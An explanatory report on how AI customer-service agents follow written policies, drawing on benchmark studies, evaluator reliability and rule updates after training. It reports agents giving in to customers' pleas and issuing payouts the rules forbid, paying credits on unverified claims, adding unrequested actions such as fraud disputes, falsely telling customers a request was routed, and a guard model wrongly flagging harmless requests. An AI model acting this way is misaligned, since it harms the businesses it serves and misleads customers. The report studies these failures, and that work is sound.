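| All 698 documents in the prompt | about 12 | not tested | about 12 |
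| Search through files on a command line | 25.5 | 24.7 | 15.7 |
| Only the documents the task needed, in the prompt | 32.7 | 39.7 | 33.3 |

The first row shows that a correct rule can be available and still be of little use. GPT-5.2 did worse with every rule in its prompt than when it had to search for them. The collection runs to about 195,000 tokens, far more than Larkfield's refund policy, but a company that pastes its whole handbook into an agent's instructions should expect a similar problem.

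Giving the models only the documents they needed eliminated about a fifth of the failures of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but only a tenth of GPT-5.2's. Therefore, difficulty finding the right documents did not cause most of the failures in March 2026.

In newer tests by Lim and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 52.7 percent of the banking tasks when the necessary documents were in the prompt, and the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 46.2 percent. When the models had to search for the documents, they solved 14.7 and 21.1 percent. Supplying the documents therefore eliminated 45 percent of Flash's failures and 32 percent of Pro's. These shares are higher than in March, partly because the search tool was small and simple, which left more room for improvement.

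Each model attempted each task only once, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 52.7 percent runs from 43 to 63. Lim and colleagues also used a different model to play the customer. Their results are good evidence that agents use the right documents better than they did in March, but weak evidence of how much better. The models that led the banking table in December may do better still. DeepSeek's models failed about half of the tasks even though they already had the documents they needed.

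### Errors that better documents do not fix

Shi and colleagues had language models explain the failed attempts and grouped the explanations. Poor search and unjustified assumptions accounted for about 23 percent of failures. In another 14.5 percent, the agent misjudged how several products or policies affected each other. About 5 percent came from doing things in the wrong order, and about 4 percent from believing the customer without checking. Together, these four groups account for less than half of the failures. The shares cover all the set-ups, including those with search.

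Individual cases show why giving an agent the correct rule may not be enough. One customer asks the agent to dispute a card payment and to raise her credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so the agent has to find an order in which both requests can succeed. Many agents instead handled the requests in the order she made them. In another case, the system reports that a dispute is still under review, and the customer then says that the bank has approved all her disputes. Many agents paid out the credits anyway. Sierra describes agents that complete the correct actions and then add one that nobody requested, such as filing a fraud dispute when replacing a card.

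More reasoning reduces these errors. With the necessary documents in the prompt, GPT-5.2 solved 15.7 percent of the tasks without reasoning and 32.7 percent at the high reasoning setting. The model, documents and tasks were the same, so the amount of computation at runtime alone can account for a large share of the error.

An external check can enforce one rule perfectly and still leave most failures in place. Lim and colleagues blocked every attempt by DeepSeek V4 Pro to change a record before it had verified the customer's identity. The share of tasks with such a change fell from 4.3 percent to zero. Overall success was 49.0 percent with the check and 46.2 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also tried building the same rule into a fixed sequence of stages that the agent had to follow. Unauthorised changes stayed at 4.4 percent, because the software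 sometimes misidentified the stage of the conversation, and success fell to 20 percent. These results support attaching checks to the tools themselves, as in the Larkfield refund example, but they also show that many failures are unrelated to forbidden actions.

### Office work with the policy in the prompt

*EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,150 tasks in customer service and seven other areas, including human resources, IT support and email. The simulated company has 164 database tables and 512 tools. The agent receives a request, the relevant policy and exactly the tools it needs. Experts wrote a plan for each task, carried it out themselves, and added database checks for the result, the permissions and any side effects. Tasks have 5.3 checks on average, and the agent must pass all of them.

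In one task, the agent had to attach a help article to a support case and label the link. The policy available to the agent requires the label "suggested" if an automated search found the article, and "resolution" if the article proved useful after the problem was solved. The agent found the article by automated search but labelled the link "resolution".

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score on EnterpriseOps-Gym, 37.4 percent. Artificial Analysis' independent version, *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), opened in July with Claude Fable 5 in the lead at 51 percent. Scores were lowest in human resources (26 percent) and IT support (28 percent) and highest in email (58 percent). On 2 December, Claude Fable 5 still led the *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark* page with 51.1 percent, although the page by then included GPT-6.2 Astra. Scores on this test have therefore not risen as the banking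 scores have.

Claude Fable 5 passed 79 percent of the individual checks. With an average of 5.3 checks per task, it would have completed only about 29 percent of tasks if checks failed independently ($0.79^{5.3} \approx 0.29$). It completed 51 percent, so its mistakes cluster in certain tasks. This helps a company that can identify those tasks and send them to employees.

Malay and colleagues tested how much planning matters by giving agents the experts' plans. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 16.7 to 55.7 percent on customer service, from 21.6 to 56.5 percent on human resources and from 17.6 to 33.3 percent on IT support. Three weaker models gained 14 to 35 points in the same areas. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 used plans it had written itself, its scores rose by only 5 to 11 points.

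Malay and colleagues conclude that planning, not tool use, is the main bottleneck. But the experts' plans also explain how the policy applies to each step, so the gain includes help with interpreting the rules. Even with such a plan, the agent failed more than 40% of the customer-service and human-resources tasks. Companies that write step-by-step procedures for their most complicated requests should expect a real benefit, but not reliable results. The PolicyGuide tests also showed gains from guiding the whole procedure.

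Agents were also poor at recognising when to refuse a task. Thirty of the 1,150 tasks are impossible because a tool is missing, the policy forbids the request or something else the task needs is unavailable. The agent succeeds on these only if it refuses and leaves no side effects. The best success rate was 53.9 percent, by GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting, which completed only 21.9 percent of tasks overall. The ranking is uncertain because it rests on so few tasks.

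Critics of preference training would expect this from models that learned to please users. Weak reasoning about the policy could also cause it, as could outcome rewards if the practice tasks rarely called for a refusal. Malay and colleagues tested only finished models, so their results do not support one of these explanations over another.

### The right outcome by the wrong procedure

Some rules govern how an agent reaches a result. For example, a bank that requires written confirmation of a reported payment error must tell the customer so and give an address. The database is the same whether or not the agent does this. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored outcome and procedure separately on 120 tasks from six regulated areas, including banking, insurance and healthcare. The agents received policy instructions. Software submitted each request only after the customer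 had confirmed the details, so one external check was already in place.

In 840 runs by seven models, the outcome was right in 582 (69.3 percent), but the outcome and procedure were both right in only 116 (13.8 percent). Yu and colleagues call the 466 runs with the right outcome but the wrong procedure "false passes", since a test of the database alone would accept them. The gap was widest in banking, where 94.3 percent of runs had the right outcome but only 5.7 percent also followed the right procedure. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash both had the right outcome in 77.5 percent of runs, but GLM-5.1 also followed the right procedure in 21.7 percent and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 13.3 percent.

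The size of the gap depends on an AI judge's decisions. Of the 466 false passes, the judge alone rejected 329, fixed rules alone rejected 38, and both rejected 99. Even if the judge were wrong about all 329, the fixed rules would still have detected a breach in 137 runs, nearly a quarter of the runs with the right outcome. One rule about the order of steps in insurance cases accounts for 47 of the 137.

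The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was probably wrong much less often than that. A human expert reviewed 120 runs and agreed with it on 88 percent of them. The published rates imply that it accepted ten runs the expert rejected and rejected four the expert accepted, so it leaned toward leniency. However, Yu and colleagues had used those runs to refine the judge's instructions, so the agreement is higher than it would be on new cases. Replacing the judge with GPT-6 Astra on 720 runs raised the share with both outcome and procedure right only from 13.9 to 14.7 percent. The gap is therefore large, though its exact size is uncertain. These figures don't measure whether a particular breach matters to the customer or to a regulator.

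The choice of checks can affect the score more than the choice of judge. In a second version of the test, where GPT-5.4 could submit requests itself, only 0.8 percent of its runs passed on both outcome and procedure. When Yu and colleagues removed the checks on how the agent submitted a request, the pass rate for the same conversations rose to 18.3 percent.

### What evaluators miss

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested how far evaluators can be trusted. Im ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini through 2,160 conversations on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench and scored each one in several ways. An AI judge that read the transcript agreed with the database score in 56.2 percent of cases, although it repeated its verdict 98.2 percent of the time. It passed 92.3 percent of the conversations that failed on the database score.

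Two people also labelled 120 of the conversations. Weighted to represent the full set, their labels agreed with the database score 81.8 percent of the time on whether the agent had handled the request correctly. The database score wrongly failed 11.2 percent of conversations and wrongly passed 7.0 percent, so it overstated the failure rate by about four points. It was still much better than the judge, which wrongly passed 39.9 percent.

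In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent made a change that the policy forbade, and the original judge passed all 11. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, passed six of them without the policy text. With the policy in its prompt, it caught all 11 but also rejected 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered fully correct. Having the right rule did not make it a reliable judge, just as it does not make a model a reliable agent. GPT-5.6 Sol also judged the CXBench runs, although there it used a checklist for each task.

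People find policy compliance hard to judge too. Im's two annotators initially agreed on it in 65 percent of cases, and in 74 percent after discussing the criteria. So some of the error in any such study reflects disagreement over what the policy required. A company can reduce this disagreement by writing rules that two trained employees would apply the same way.

### Customers who push back

The agent's success also depends on how the customer behaves. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept each task fixed and changed the simulated customer, who followed a private description of their expectations and manner, with a neutral customer as the reference. On customer-service tasks based on written policies, the 20 models scored between 22.7 percent (MiniMax M3) and 94.2 percent (Gemini 3.8). Results in other fields did not reliably predict these scores, since MiniMax M3 had the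 highest score on health consultations.

Deng and colleagues separately measured whether the assistant met each customer's expressed needs, and found that assistants that performed tasks well did not always do so. In preference training, a reward based on customers' reactions may therefore favour a different model from a reward based on correct handling. The overall scores do not show how often an agent gave in to a customer who objected to a correct refusal. The banking agents that paid out credits on a customer's word are more direct evidence that customer pressure can override a rule the agent has.

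Simulated customers also introduce measurement error. In the banking tests, Shi and colleagues had annotators check 194 conversations and found only four in which the simulated customer made a mistake that could prevent success. But a simulated customer can behave plausibly and still affect the result. Lim and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 Flash made unauthorised changes in 32.0 percent of tasks with one model playing the customer and in 10.4 percent with a stronger one. Real customers may be more confused, more persistent or less honest than either, so a company should examine its own conversations before relying on any of these figures.

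### Faulty answer keys

A database score is reliable only if the target it checks against is correct. Princeton's HAL leaderboard, in *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, reports that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults in their grading or description. Some answer keys contain the wrong passenger details, and some require a cancellation that the policy forbids, so an agent that follows the policy fails those tasks. If all 24 faults worked against the agent, a perfect agent would score only 52 percent. The leaderboard now also offers a set of 26 tasks without known faults, and systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* reports that the developers released corrected tasks in March 2026.

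Reviewers can miss test faults that raise an agent's score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes an automated review in which GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read failed runs along with the policy and the answer key, and decided whether the agent or the task was at fault. A review of failed runs cannot find an answer key that accepts a wrong action. Including test tasks as examples in an agent's instructions can also inflate its score, and in December 2025 Princeton removed one agent's results from *TAU-bench Airline* for this reason.

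Newer test sets have been reviewed more carefully. For the banking tasks, two people who had not written them checked every target and worked through at least one correct solution by hand. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a related test with emotional customers, shows the need for such checks, since manual review found that 101 of its 580 tasks needed correction. The old airline scores are therefore poor evidence of how often agents break rules. The banking results are stronger evidence, and faulty keys alone are unlikely to explain failure rates of around 50 percent.

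### From test scores to error rates in use

None of these scores measures the error rate in live use. EnterpriseOps-Gym sets minimum levels of complexity for its tasks, and the banking tasks steer conversations toward exceptions and requests that the agent must refuse. Ordinary customer service includes many simple requests. Suppose that 95 percent of Larkfield's cancellations are simple and the agent gets 1 percent of those wrong, while the other 5 percent are as hard as the banking tasks and the agent gets 49 percent of those wrong. Its overall error rate is then 3.4 percent, and the hard cases account for nearly three-quarters of the errors.

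Live use can also be harder than these tests, in which the documents are correct and up to date and the tools work as described. A company may have two versions of a rule in circulation, or a booking system that returns incomplete records. The closest figure from the field comes from T-Tech, whose assessors recorded errors in 12 percent of consultations. T-Tech's agent could only give information, so the figure is weak evidence about agents that pay refunds.

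The tests show that correct documents are not enough for complicated requests. This weakens the case for simply editing a document and relying on the agent to follow it, but not the case for attaching checks to tools. The rapid rise in banking scores supports the view that better models remove many errors, but it does not show which part of their training was responsible.

### Isolating the effect of preference training

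All of these studies tested finished models, whose errors reflect every stage of training, so none of them isolates the effect of RLHF. Comparing two companies' models does not isolate it either, because the models differ in all of those stages.

A suitable experiment would train one base model on one set of demonstrations, then make three copies and train each with the same prompts and the same amount of computation. The first copy would go through preference training on pairs of answers. The second would only learn to imitate the preferred answer from each pair. These two copies would see the same good answers, but only the first would learn from comparing them with worse ones. The third copy would train on outcome rewards, to show whether a different signal does better.

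All three copies would then handle the same tasks with the same tools and simulated customers, and the necessary rules would be in the prompt. Half of the customers would object to a correct decision. The researchers would count wrong database changes, missed steps in the procedure, false promises and wrongful refusals separately, because preference training may reduce one kind of error and increase another. If the preference-trained copy matched the imitation-trained copy with cooperative customers but made more wrong changes or false promises when customers objected, this would support the claim that approval-based rewards teach agents to give in. If it made fewer errors than the imitation-trained copy with both groups of customers, this would count against the claim.

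The experiment would need more tasks than the banking set contains. Suppose that two copies get different results on a share $d$ of the tasks and that their true success rates differ by $\delta$. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of tasks must be about

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,d}{\delta^2}$$

When Lim and colleagues compared agents with and without extra written procedures, the results differed on about 15 percent of tasks. At that rate ($d = 0.15$), the 97 banking tasks are enough to reliably detect only a gap of 11 points or more, and detecting a 5-point gap would take about 470 tasks. EnterpriseOps-Gym has enough tasks for that, but researchers would need to add customers to it to test the effect of pressure. They should also repeat the training from several random starting points, because two runs of the same procedure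 can produce models that differ by a few points.

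## What happens when the rules change after training

An agent can act on an old rule for three reasons. Training may have given the model a habit that persists after the policy text changes. The documents the agent reads may still include the old text. Or the company may have changed the rule but not yet released the updated agent. In early June, any of these could lead Larkfield Air's agent to pay a refund under the old 24-hour limit. These causes need different remedies. Editing a document is quick but does not remove a trained habit. Retraining can remove the habit, but it takes time.

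### The delay before a new rule takes effect

Suppose that a rule changes every 30 days and that the company needs 10 days to retrain, test and release its agent. If it starts on the day of each change, the agent is out of date for 10 days in every 30, or a third of the time. More generally, if a change takes $L$ days to reach the deployed agent and the rule changes every $T$ days, then

$$\text{share of time out of date} = \min\Big(1,\; \frac{L}{T}\Big)$$

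If updating the agent takes as long as the time between rule changes, the agent never applies the current rule. If the rules change about once a month and the update is an edit to the policy text that takes two hours to draft, review and publish, the agent is out of date 0.3 percent of the time.

The share of decisions the agent gets wrong is smaller than the share of time it is out of date, because most cases don't depend on the change. If one Larkfield cancellation in ten falls between the old limit and the new one, and the agent gets all of these wrong until the new release, a 10-day delay causes errors in about 3.3 percent of cancellations. But companies have many rules, and with ten that each change every 30 days on different dates, three or four are out of date at any moment. Combining several changes into one retraining run costs less but delays the earliest change.

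Advance notice can remove the delay. If Larkfield decides in mid-May to change the limit on 1 June, it can retrain the agent in time to release it that morning. Court rulings and new kinds of fraud rarely come with such notice. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, notes that traditional RLHF can incorporate an update only by rerunning the whole procedure, which becomes impractical when regulations require targeted corrections.

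Until the model is retrained, developers can put the new rule in the prompt. This works only if the model follows the prompt instead of what it learned earlier.

### Old rules in the weights, new rules in the prompt

*Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the rules change after training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads text and images, to follow a policy without having it in the prompt, which shortened the prompt by up to 93.9 percent. One of their policies describes 13 tools and 24 rules for calling them, some of which depend on the user or the version of the tool. Another is a six-level decision tree about what appears in a picture.

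Their best method, TriMPI, trains the model in three stages. The model first learns to predict the policy text itself, then imitates worked examples of reasoning from the policy, and finally trains with GRPO, the outcome-based method described earlier. In this last stage, half of the attempts come from a version of the prompt that includes the policy, so the model has some good attempts to learn from.

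After training, Wang and colleagues changed some of the rules, put the changed rules in the prompt and measured whether the model followed them, a test they call Policy Override. In a separate test, they put the original rules back in the prompt. The table gives the scores on the tool policy, each of which averages the model's accuracy in choosing the tool and in filling in the values.

| Training | Original rules, not in prompt | Original rules, in prompt | Changed rules, in prompt |
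|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 21.5 | 19.4 |
| Imitation of worked reasoning | 54.5 | 42.3 | 38.7 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 72.2 | 57.0 | 46.3 |
| TriMPI with GRPO | 81.1 | 66.8 | 63.0 |

The TriMPI model scored 18 points lower on the changed rules than on the original ones, but putting the original rules back in the prompt also lowered its score by 14 points. On the text version of the decision tree, the model scored 65.9 without the policy, 35.2 with the original policy in the prompt and 48.7 with a changed one. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from a prompt unlike those the model has to handle after training, rather than from a conflict between the old and new rules. The 18-point and 14-point drops are only roughly comparable, because the two tests use different prompts.

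Some results also suggest that models kept applying the rules they had learned in training. The model trained with imitation and GRPO lost a further 11 points when the rules in its prompt changed. Another model, trained to give answers without reasoning, scored 5.4 on the changed decision tree, below the 13.2 scored by a model with no training on the task.

Even so, every trained model followed the changed tool policy better than the untrained one did, probably because training had also taught the models to use the tools. Putting a new rule in the prompt therefore helps an agent trained on an old one, but does not fully solve the problem. The results also suggest that a company should keep the policy in the prompt during training if it plans to change the policy later. Stronger models may need less training. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 56.0 with the original tool rules in its prompt and no training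 on the task. None of these models learned the rules from preference labels, so the test does not measure how much preference training would hinder an update.

### Adding a rule to a guard model

Some updates add a rule without reversing an old one. In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated such an update for BabelGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard model that, like gpt-oss-safeguard, judges messages against a written policy. They extracted safety rules from 17 regulatory sources, including laws, drafts and guidelines, then generated requests and answers that either broke or followed each rule.

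The first stage of training left out a random tenth of the rules, and the model was then tested on those rules. The update trained it on the missing rules, along with about five examples for each rule it had already learned. The table gives F1 scores for the rules added in the update.

| Stage of the update | Direct requests | Requests in professional language | Model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the rule, without its text | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
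| Before training on the rule, with its text | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| After training on the rule, with its text | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Supplying the text alone produced nearly three-fifths of the average improvement, and a company could do that on the day a rule takes effect. Training added the rest. For requests in professional language, training raised the share of violations the model caught from 72 to 96 percent, but it also raised the share of harmless requests the model wrongly flagged from 4 to 18 percent. In customer service, similar errors would mean refusing customers what they are entitled to.

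After the update, the model did equally well on the older rules and the new ones. This is encouraging, but a direct test of forgetting would compare its performance on the older rules before and after the update. The training and test examples also came from the same templates, which may inflate the retrained model's scores. The most important limitation is that the update contained no rule that reversed an earlier one, so the results don't show how the model would handle a refund deadline that moves from 24 to 72 hours. They do support using new text immediately and retraining later if tests show a benefit.

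### Preference training when preferences drift

Research on preference training usually treats change as drift in what raters prefer. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, proposed an early remedy, which gives older labels less weight. It modifies DPO, the method that trains a model directly on pairs of answers:

$$L = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log \sigma(h_i)$$

Here $t_i$ is when a rater made choice $i$, $T$ is the present, and $h_i$ measures how much training has raised the likelihood of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$ every label counts equally, as in ordinary DPO, and with $\gamma = 0.95$ a label loses 5 percent of its weight with each time step.

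Son and colleagues simulated a sudden change in preferences by labelling the earlier data with one reward model and the later data with another, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B. When the change was recent and affected most pairs, ordinary DPO learned the old preferences because most of the labels still reflected them. The version that discounts older data predicted the new preferences better, by as much as 20 percent. When no more than 70 percent of the pairs changed, the two methods did about equally well. Adding the time step to the prompt made no meaningful difference. Unlike a copy of the new policy, a time step contains no information about what changed.

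Discounting loses useful information when only one rule has changed. Suppose Larkfield has long collected the same number of labels every day. With $\gamma = 0.95$ per day, the labels from June take 14 days to outweigh all the earlier ones. With $\gamma = 0.7$ they take two days, but the whole collection then carries only about as much weight as three days of fresh labels. Most of the discarded information concerns rules still in force. Removing only the labels that depended on the old deadline, as described earlier, avoids this loss.

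*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) addresses the problem of forgetting too much. It leaves the language models unchanged and trains a small separate model to choose among candidate answers. When this model's prediction of a user's rating is unexpectedly wrong, *PEARL* restores uncertainty only about the features involved in the mistake, because a user who starts to want longer answers, for example, still wants accurate ones. With moderate simulated drift, this selector scored 4.0 points above one that always picked the answer with the highest predicted rating, and 3 to 10 points above methods that forget everything at the same rate.

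Such a selector needs only milliseconds of computing time to adapt, but it must first make mistakes and receive accurate ratings. If the ratings come from customers, a refund that the new rule forbids may earn a good rating, and the selector then won't learn to avoid such refunds. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) warns that judgments collected in a single session may not be stable, and that only data gathered over time can show whether and how preferences change.

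Developers can also show a reward model a few examples of the new preferences in its prompt instead of retraining it. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that if each example records only which of two answers the rater chose, even unlimited data would not, in general, let the model recover preferences unlike those it was trained on. Also recording how long raters took to choose makes recovery possible. The result applies to preferences that a model must infer from choices, not to written rules such as a deadline.

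A second round of preference training can also undo some of what the first taught. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on one objective and then another. They measured the share of answer pairs on which the trained model favoured the better answer more strongly than the original model did, so 50 percent means no overall change. The model scored 66.1 percent on helpfulness after training on it, but only 55.4 percent after later training on harmlessness. With a different dataset that had a much stronger safety signal, harmlessness stayed at about 96 percent after later training on helpfulness. In other combinations, the second round improved the score on the first objective.

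Bhandari and colleagues found that the damage occurred even though the two objectives changed the model's parameters in nearly unrelated directions, with little sign that they pulled against each other. A company therefore can't assume that training on a new baggage rule will leave the model's handling of refunds intact just because the topics seem separate. It has to retest the unchanged rules after each round. The experiments contained no reversed labels, so a changed deadline could do more damage than the researchers observed.

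Better methods for learning from drifting ratings solve a harder problem than the company has when its rules are written and dated. They are more useful for matters that no policy covers, such as how much detail customers want. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) stores even these preferences outside the model's weights, in a memory that the agent updates when a user's wishes change.

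### Keeping an agent's documents up to date

If the current rules are kept in text, someone has to maintain it. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well AI agents do this work. A "builder" agent reads a company's documents and internal chats and uses them to write a separate support agent, including its prompts, notes and tools. The original files then disappear unless the builder has saved them in the support agent. At each later stage, some policies change, and the builder has to update the support agent using new documents that come without a list of changes.

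The test has 668 support tickets in three settings. The document set for Redwood Inference, an invented company that runs AI models for other businesses, grows from 26 to 79 documents over six stages. Skyway Air, an invented airline, begins with over 10,000 documents, few of which contain the rules that decide the tickets. Its policies also go through six stages, and each update changes three to nine rules. The third setting keeps 67 Redwood tickets fixed and varies only the quality of the documents. The test used seven builder models, six of them in the Skyway setting. The 50 complete runs produced 15,571 conversations.

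In each conversation, the support agent had to learn the facts from company records and a simulated customer, who behaved in one of 14 ways. A program then checked the final records and the agent's actions. GPT-5.6 Sol played both the support agent and the customer in every run, so differences in the results came from what the builders had made. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout, and Skyway's deadlines and amounts were invented, so training on an earlier version of the airline's rules can't explain the errors. General ideas about how airlines behave might explain some of them.

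For Skyway, each builder had to make six kinds of support agent. Two kinds kept the original documents. The other four used a compiled version, in which the builder had rewritten the rules as linked notes, as prompts and workflows, or as a graph of facts. Some agents looked things up with shell commands, which list, search and open files, and some used a search index that returns short passages. The table shows the percentage of tickets resolved correctly, averaged over the six builders.

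| What the support agent used | New rules | Unchanged rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph of facts | 59 | 53 | 55 |
| Compiled notes, shell commands | 57 | 56 | 51 |
| Compiled prompts and workflows, no search | 57 | 54 | 51 |
| Original documents, shell commands | 56 | 52 | 45 |
| Compiled notes, search index | 49 | 45 | 46 |
| Original documents, search index | 47 | 41 | 34 |

Agents that used the original documents had a success rate 11 to 13 percentage points lower on changed-rule tickets than on new-rule tickets. For agents that used compiled notes, the drop was only 3 to 7 points. The two groups contain different tickets, so some of each drop may reflect harder tickets. Comparing agents within each group avoids this problem. Agents using shell commands did almost equally well on new rules with the original documents (56 percent) and the compiled notes (57 percent), but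 on changed rules they did six points better with the compiled notes. For agents using a search index, the advantage of compiled notes grew from two points on new rules to twelve on changed rules.

Devanathan and colleagues attribute the difference to what happens to the old text. A builder that rewrites a note replaces the old rule with the new one, but a builder that saves the original files keeps last year's playbook next to this year's, and the agent has to work out which one applies during the conversation. A search index makes this harder because it can return a passage without the heading that marks it as a draft or an archived page.

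Compiling the documents takes more work at each update, but the notes are shorter, so each conversation costs less than half as much. The saving covered the extra cost after about 80 tickets. Larkfield should therefore keep one current page for each rule instead of adding every announcement to a searchable archive. If the 72-hour limit applied only to tickets bought from 1 June, deleting the old limit would cause new errors, so the page would have to give both limits and say which bookings each covers.

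Some of the updates also went wrong. At one stage of the Redwood tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 looked for changed documents by their modification dates, missed dozens of new pages and produced a much worse agent. At another stage, a new limit on prompt length took effect. Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3 had tested their agents without the limit, and the agents failed because their prompts were too long. Even text updates therefore need testing under live conditions.

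### When old versions accumulate

An outdated page does not always mislead an agent. On one Skyway ticket about a hotel refund, agents that held three or four old versions of the rule passed all 14 attempts. Overall, a missing rule did more harm than an extra old one. Agents that searched the original Skyway documents with shell commands held outdated versions of nearly a third of the current rules. Yet on average they did about as well as agents with compiled prompts, partly because they almost never lacked a rule.

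The damage was large when many old versions had built up. When the agent had every rule it needed, about seven in ten Skyway tickets succeeded if there were few old versions, but only about one in three did if there were six or more. Success halved again when the agent also failed to get a decisive fact from the customer. The number of old versions was not randomly assigned, and rules that change often may be harder to apply for other reasons. The pattern is still a good reason to remove outdated text at every update, especially since removal takes little effort.

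Old text can also cause errors where the current policy has a gap. In the setting with 67 fixed tickets, adding drafts and archived pages that contradicted the current rules did not reduce accuracy, because the pages carried clear dates or labels and most builders discarded them. Deleting decisive clauses from two rules, however, lowered the success rate by a median of 15 points. One deleted clause named the team responsible for exporting audit logs. Without it, the correct response was to leave the team field unchanged or pass the case to a person. Agents from six of the seven builders failed every such ticket. They sent the requests to a team that appeared only in a retired note and told the customer they had done so.

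If Larkfield abolishes an exception and deletes the page describing it, an agent may rely on an old chat message that still mentions the exception. Replacing the page with a short statement that the exception ended on 1 June is safer.

### Failures with every rule present

Four in ten Skyway tickets failed even when the support agent had every rule it needed. To find out why, Devanathan and colleagues assigned each failed check to the builder or the support agent. They assigned it to the builder if the support agent could not run properly or if its files lacked a necessary rule. Otherwise, they assigned it to the support agent and recorded whether the agent had failed to obtain a fact from the customer, crashed or produced the wrong result. A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, looked for the rules and had to quote the exact words from the files, and software confirmed each quotation.

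In every setting, the support agent caused most of the failures. On Skyway, missing rules, missing customer facts and wrong actions each accounted for roughly a third. On the smaller Redwood collection, most failures were wrong actions. The agents guessed at details, closed tickets early or passed them on instead of asking a question.

This division of blame probably overstates the runtime model's fault. Suppose a builder leaves both the 24-hour and the 72-hour limit in Larkfield's files, and the agent applies the wrong one. Because the current rule is present, the method counts this as the agent's error, although the builder should have removed the old limit. The failure rate also depends on how much the agent has to search. When it had the necessary rule, it failed about four in ten tickets if it had to search the original documents with shell commands, but about one in four if it worked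 from compiled prompts. Better maintenance can therefore prevent some of the errors that count as runtime failures.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Each combination of builder and design ran only once, so a difference of a few points may be due to chance. All the support agents used the same model, and a stronger one might handle old versions better or need less help from compiled notes. The comparison between designs is more reliable than any single score, since each design was tested on the same 311 tickets with six builders. In real companies, contradictory pages may be undated, which would make an update harder than it was here.

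### Polite requests to ignore a rule

An updated rule has no effect if a customer can persuade the agent to ignore it. One Skyway ticket contained a supposed system override that ordered the agent to issue a $500 travel credit. No agent issued the credit. In 27 runs, the builders had left out the airline's rule against such instructions, and the runtime model still rejected this overt manipulation.

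Ordinary requests were far more effective. Some customers asked the agent to waive a 72-hour cancellation rule, or to make a family exception for a booking they had no authority over. Roughly nine in ten agents issued payouts that the airline did not owe, even when the rule was in their files. Critics of preference training expect this behaviour from a sycophantic model, and Devanathan and colleagues attribute it to the model's "helpfulness bias".

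They did not test that explanation by removing the suspected cause and repeating the tickets. The builders had also given the agents refund and credit tools that did not check eligibility, and the agents may have misread the rule or acted before checking it. Results with customers who corrected their own mistakes, and were not asking for a favour, give some support to the last possibility. Agents succeeded less than half as often with these customers as with cooperative ones, largely because they changed records or paid out before the customer could correct the mistake.

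Two comparisons would help to separate the explanations. The first would repeat the same ticket with a customer who asks for the refund but doesn't plead for an exception. If the agent still issued the refund, pressure from the customer would not be the main cause. The second would run these tickets on preference-trained and imitation-trained copies of the same model, as in the experiment proposed earlier.

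Most of the few agents that refused had designs that required them to work through a list of conditions before paying. A company can add such a list, or an external check on the refund tool, before it knows the cause, as long as it updates them together with the policy.

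## Whether average gains reach rare and costly cases

An agent that keeps up with every rule change can still make its few remaining mistakes in the most expensive cases. Suppose 990 of every 1,000 Larkfield cancellations are ordinary, and the agent gets 10 percent of them wrong, at a cost of €50 per mistake. The other ten are group bookings, where cancelling the wrong tickets costs €5,000, and the agent gets half of them wrong. Mistakes then cost about €30,000 per 1,000 cancellations. If better training halves the error rate on ordinary cases but leaves the rate on group bookings unchanged, the overall error rate falls from 10.4 to about 5.5 percent, but the cost falls by only about 8 percent.

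The mean error rate counts every mistake equally. If cases of kind $i$ make up a share $f_i$ of the total, the agent gets a share $e_i$ of them wrong, and each mistake costs $c_i$ on average, then

$$\text{mean error rate} = \sum_i f_i e_i, \qquad \text{mean cost per case} = \sum_i f_i e_i c_i$$

A type of case too rare to affect the first sum can dominate the second. Such cases are often missing from the preference data, so a company has to measure $e_i$ for them directly.

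### Two agents with the same average

Repeating each task reveals something that the mean hides. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability that an agent completes task $i$ correctly in one attempt. If attempts are independent, it succeeds in all of $k$ attempts with probability $\rho_i^k$. Averaging over $M$ tasks gives

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\rho_i^{\,k}$$

Two agents with the same 90 percent average success rate can differ in pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight independent trials. An agent that succeeds with probability 0.9 on every task has a pass^8 of $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth has a pass^8 of 0.9.

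The second agent is easier to manage if its failures cost little, because a company can find them in testing and send those cases to employees. But if the tenth task is the group booking, the second agent fails every group that contacts the airline. The first agent can make mistakes on any task, although running each task twice and comparing the results would expose many of them. Pass^k distinguishes the two agents but does not account for the cost of their failures.

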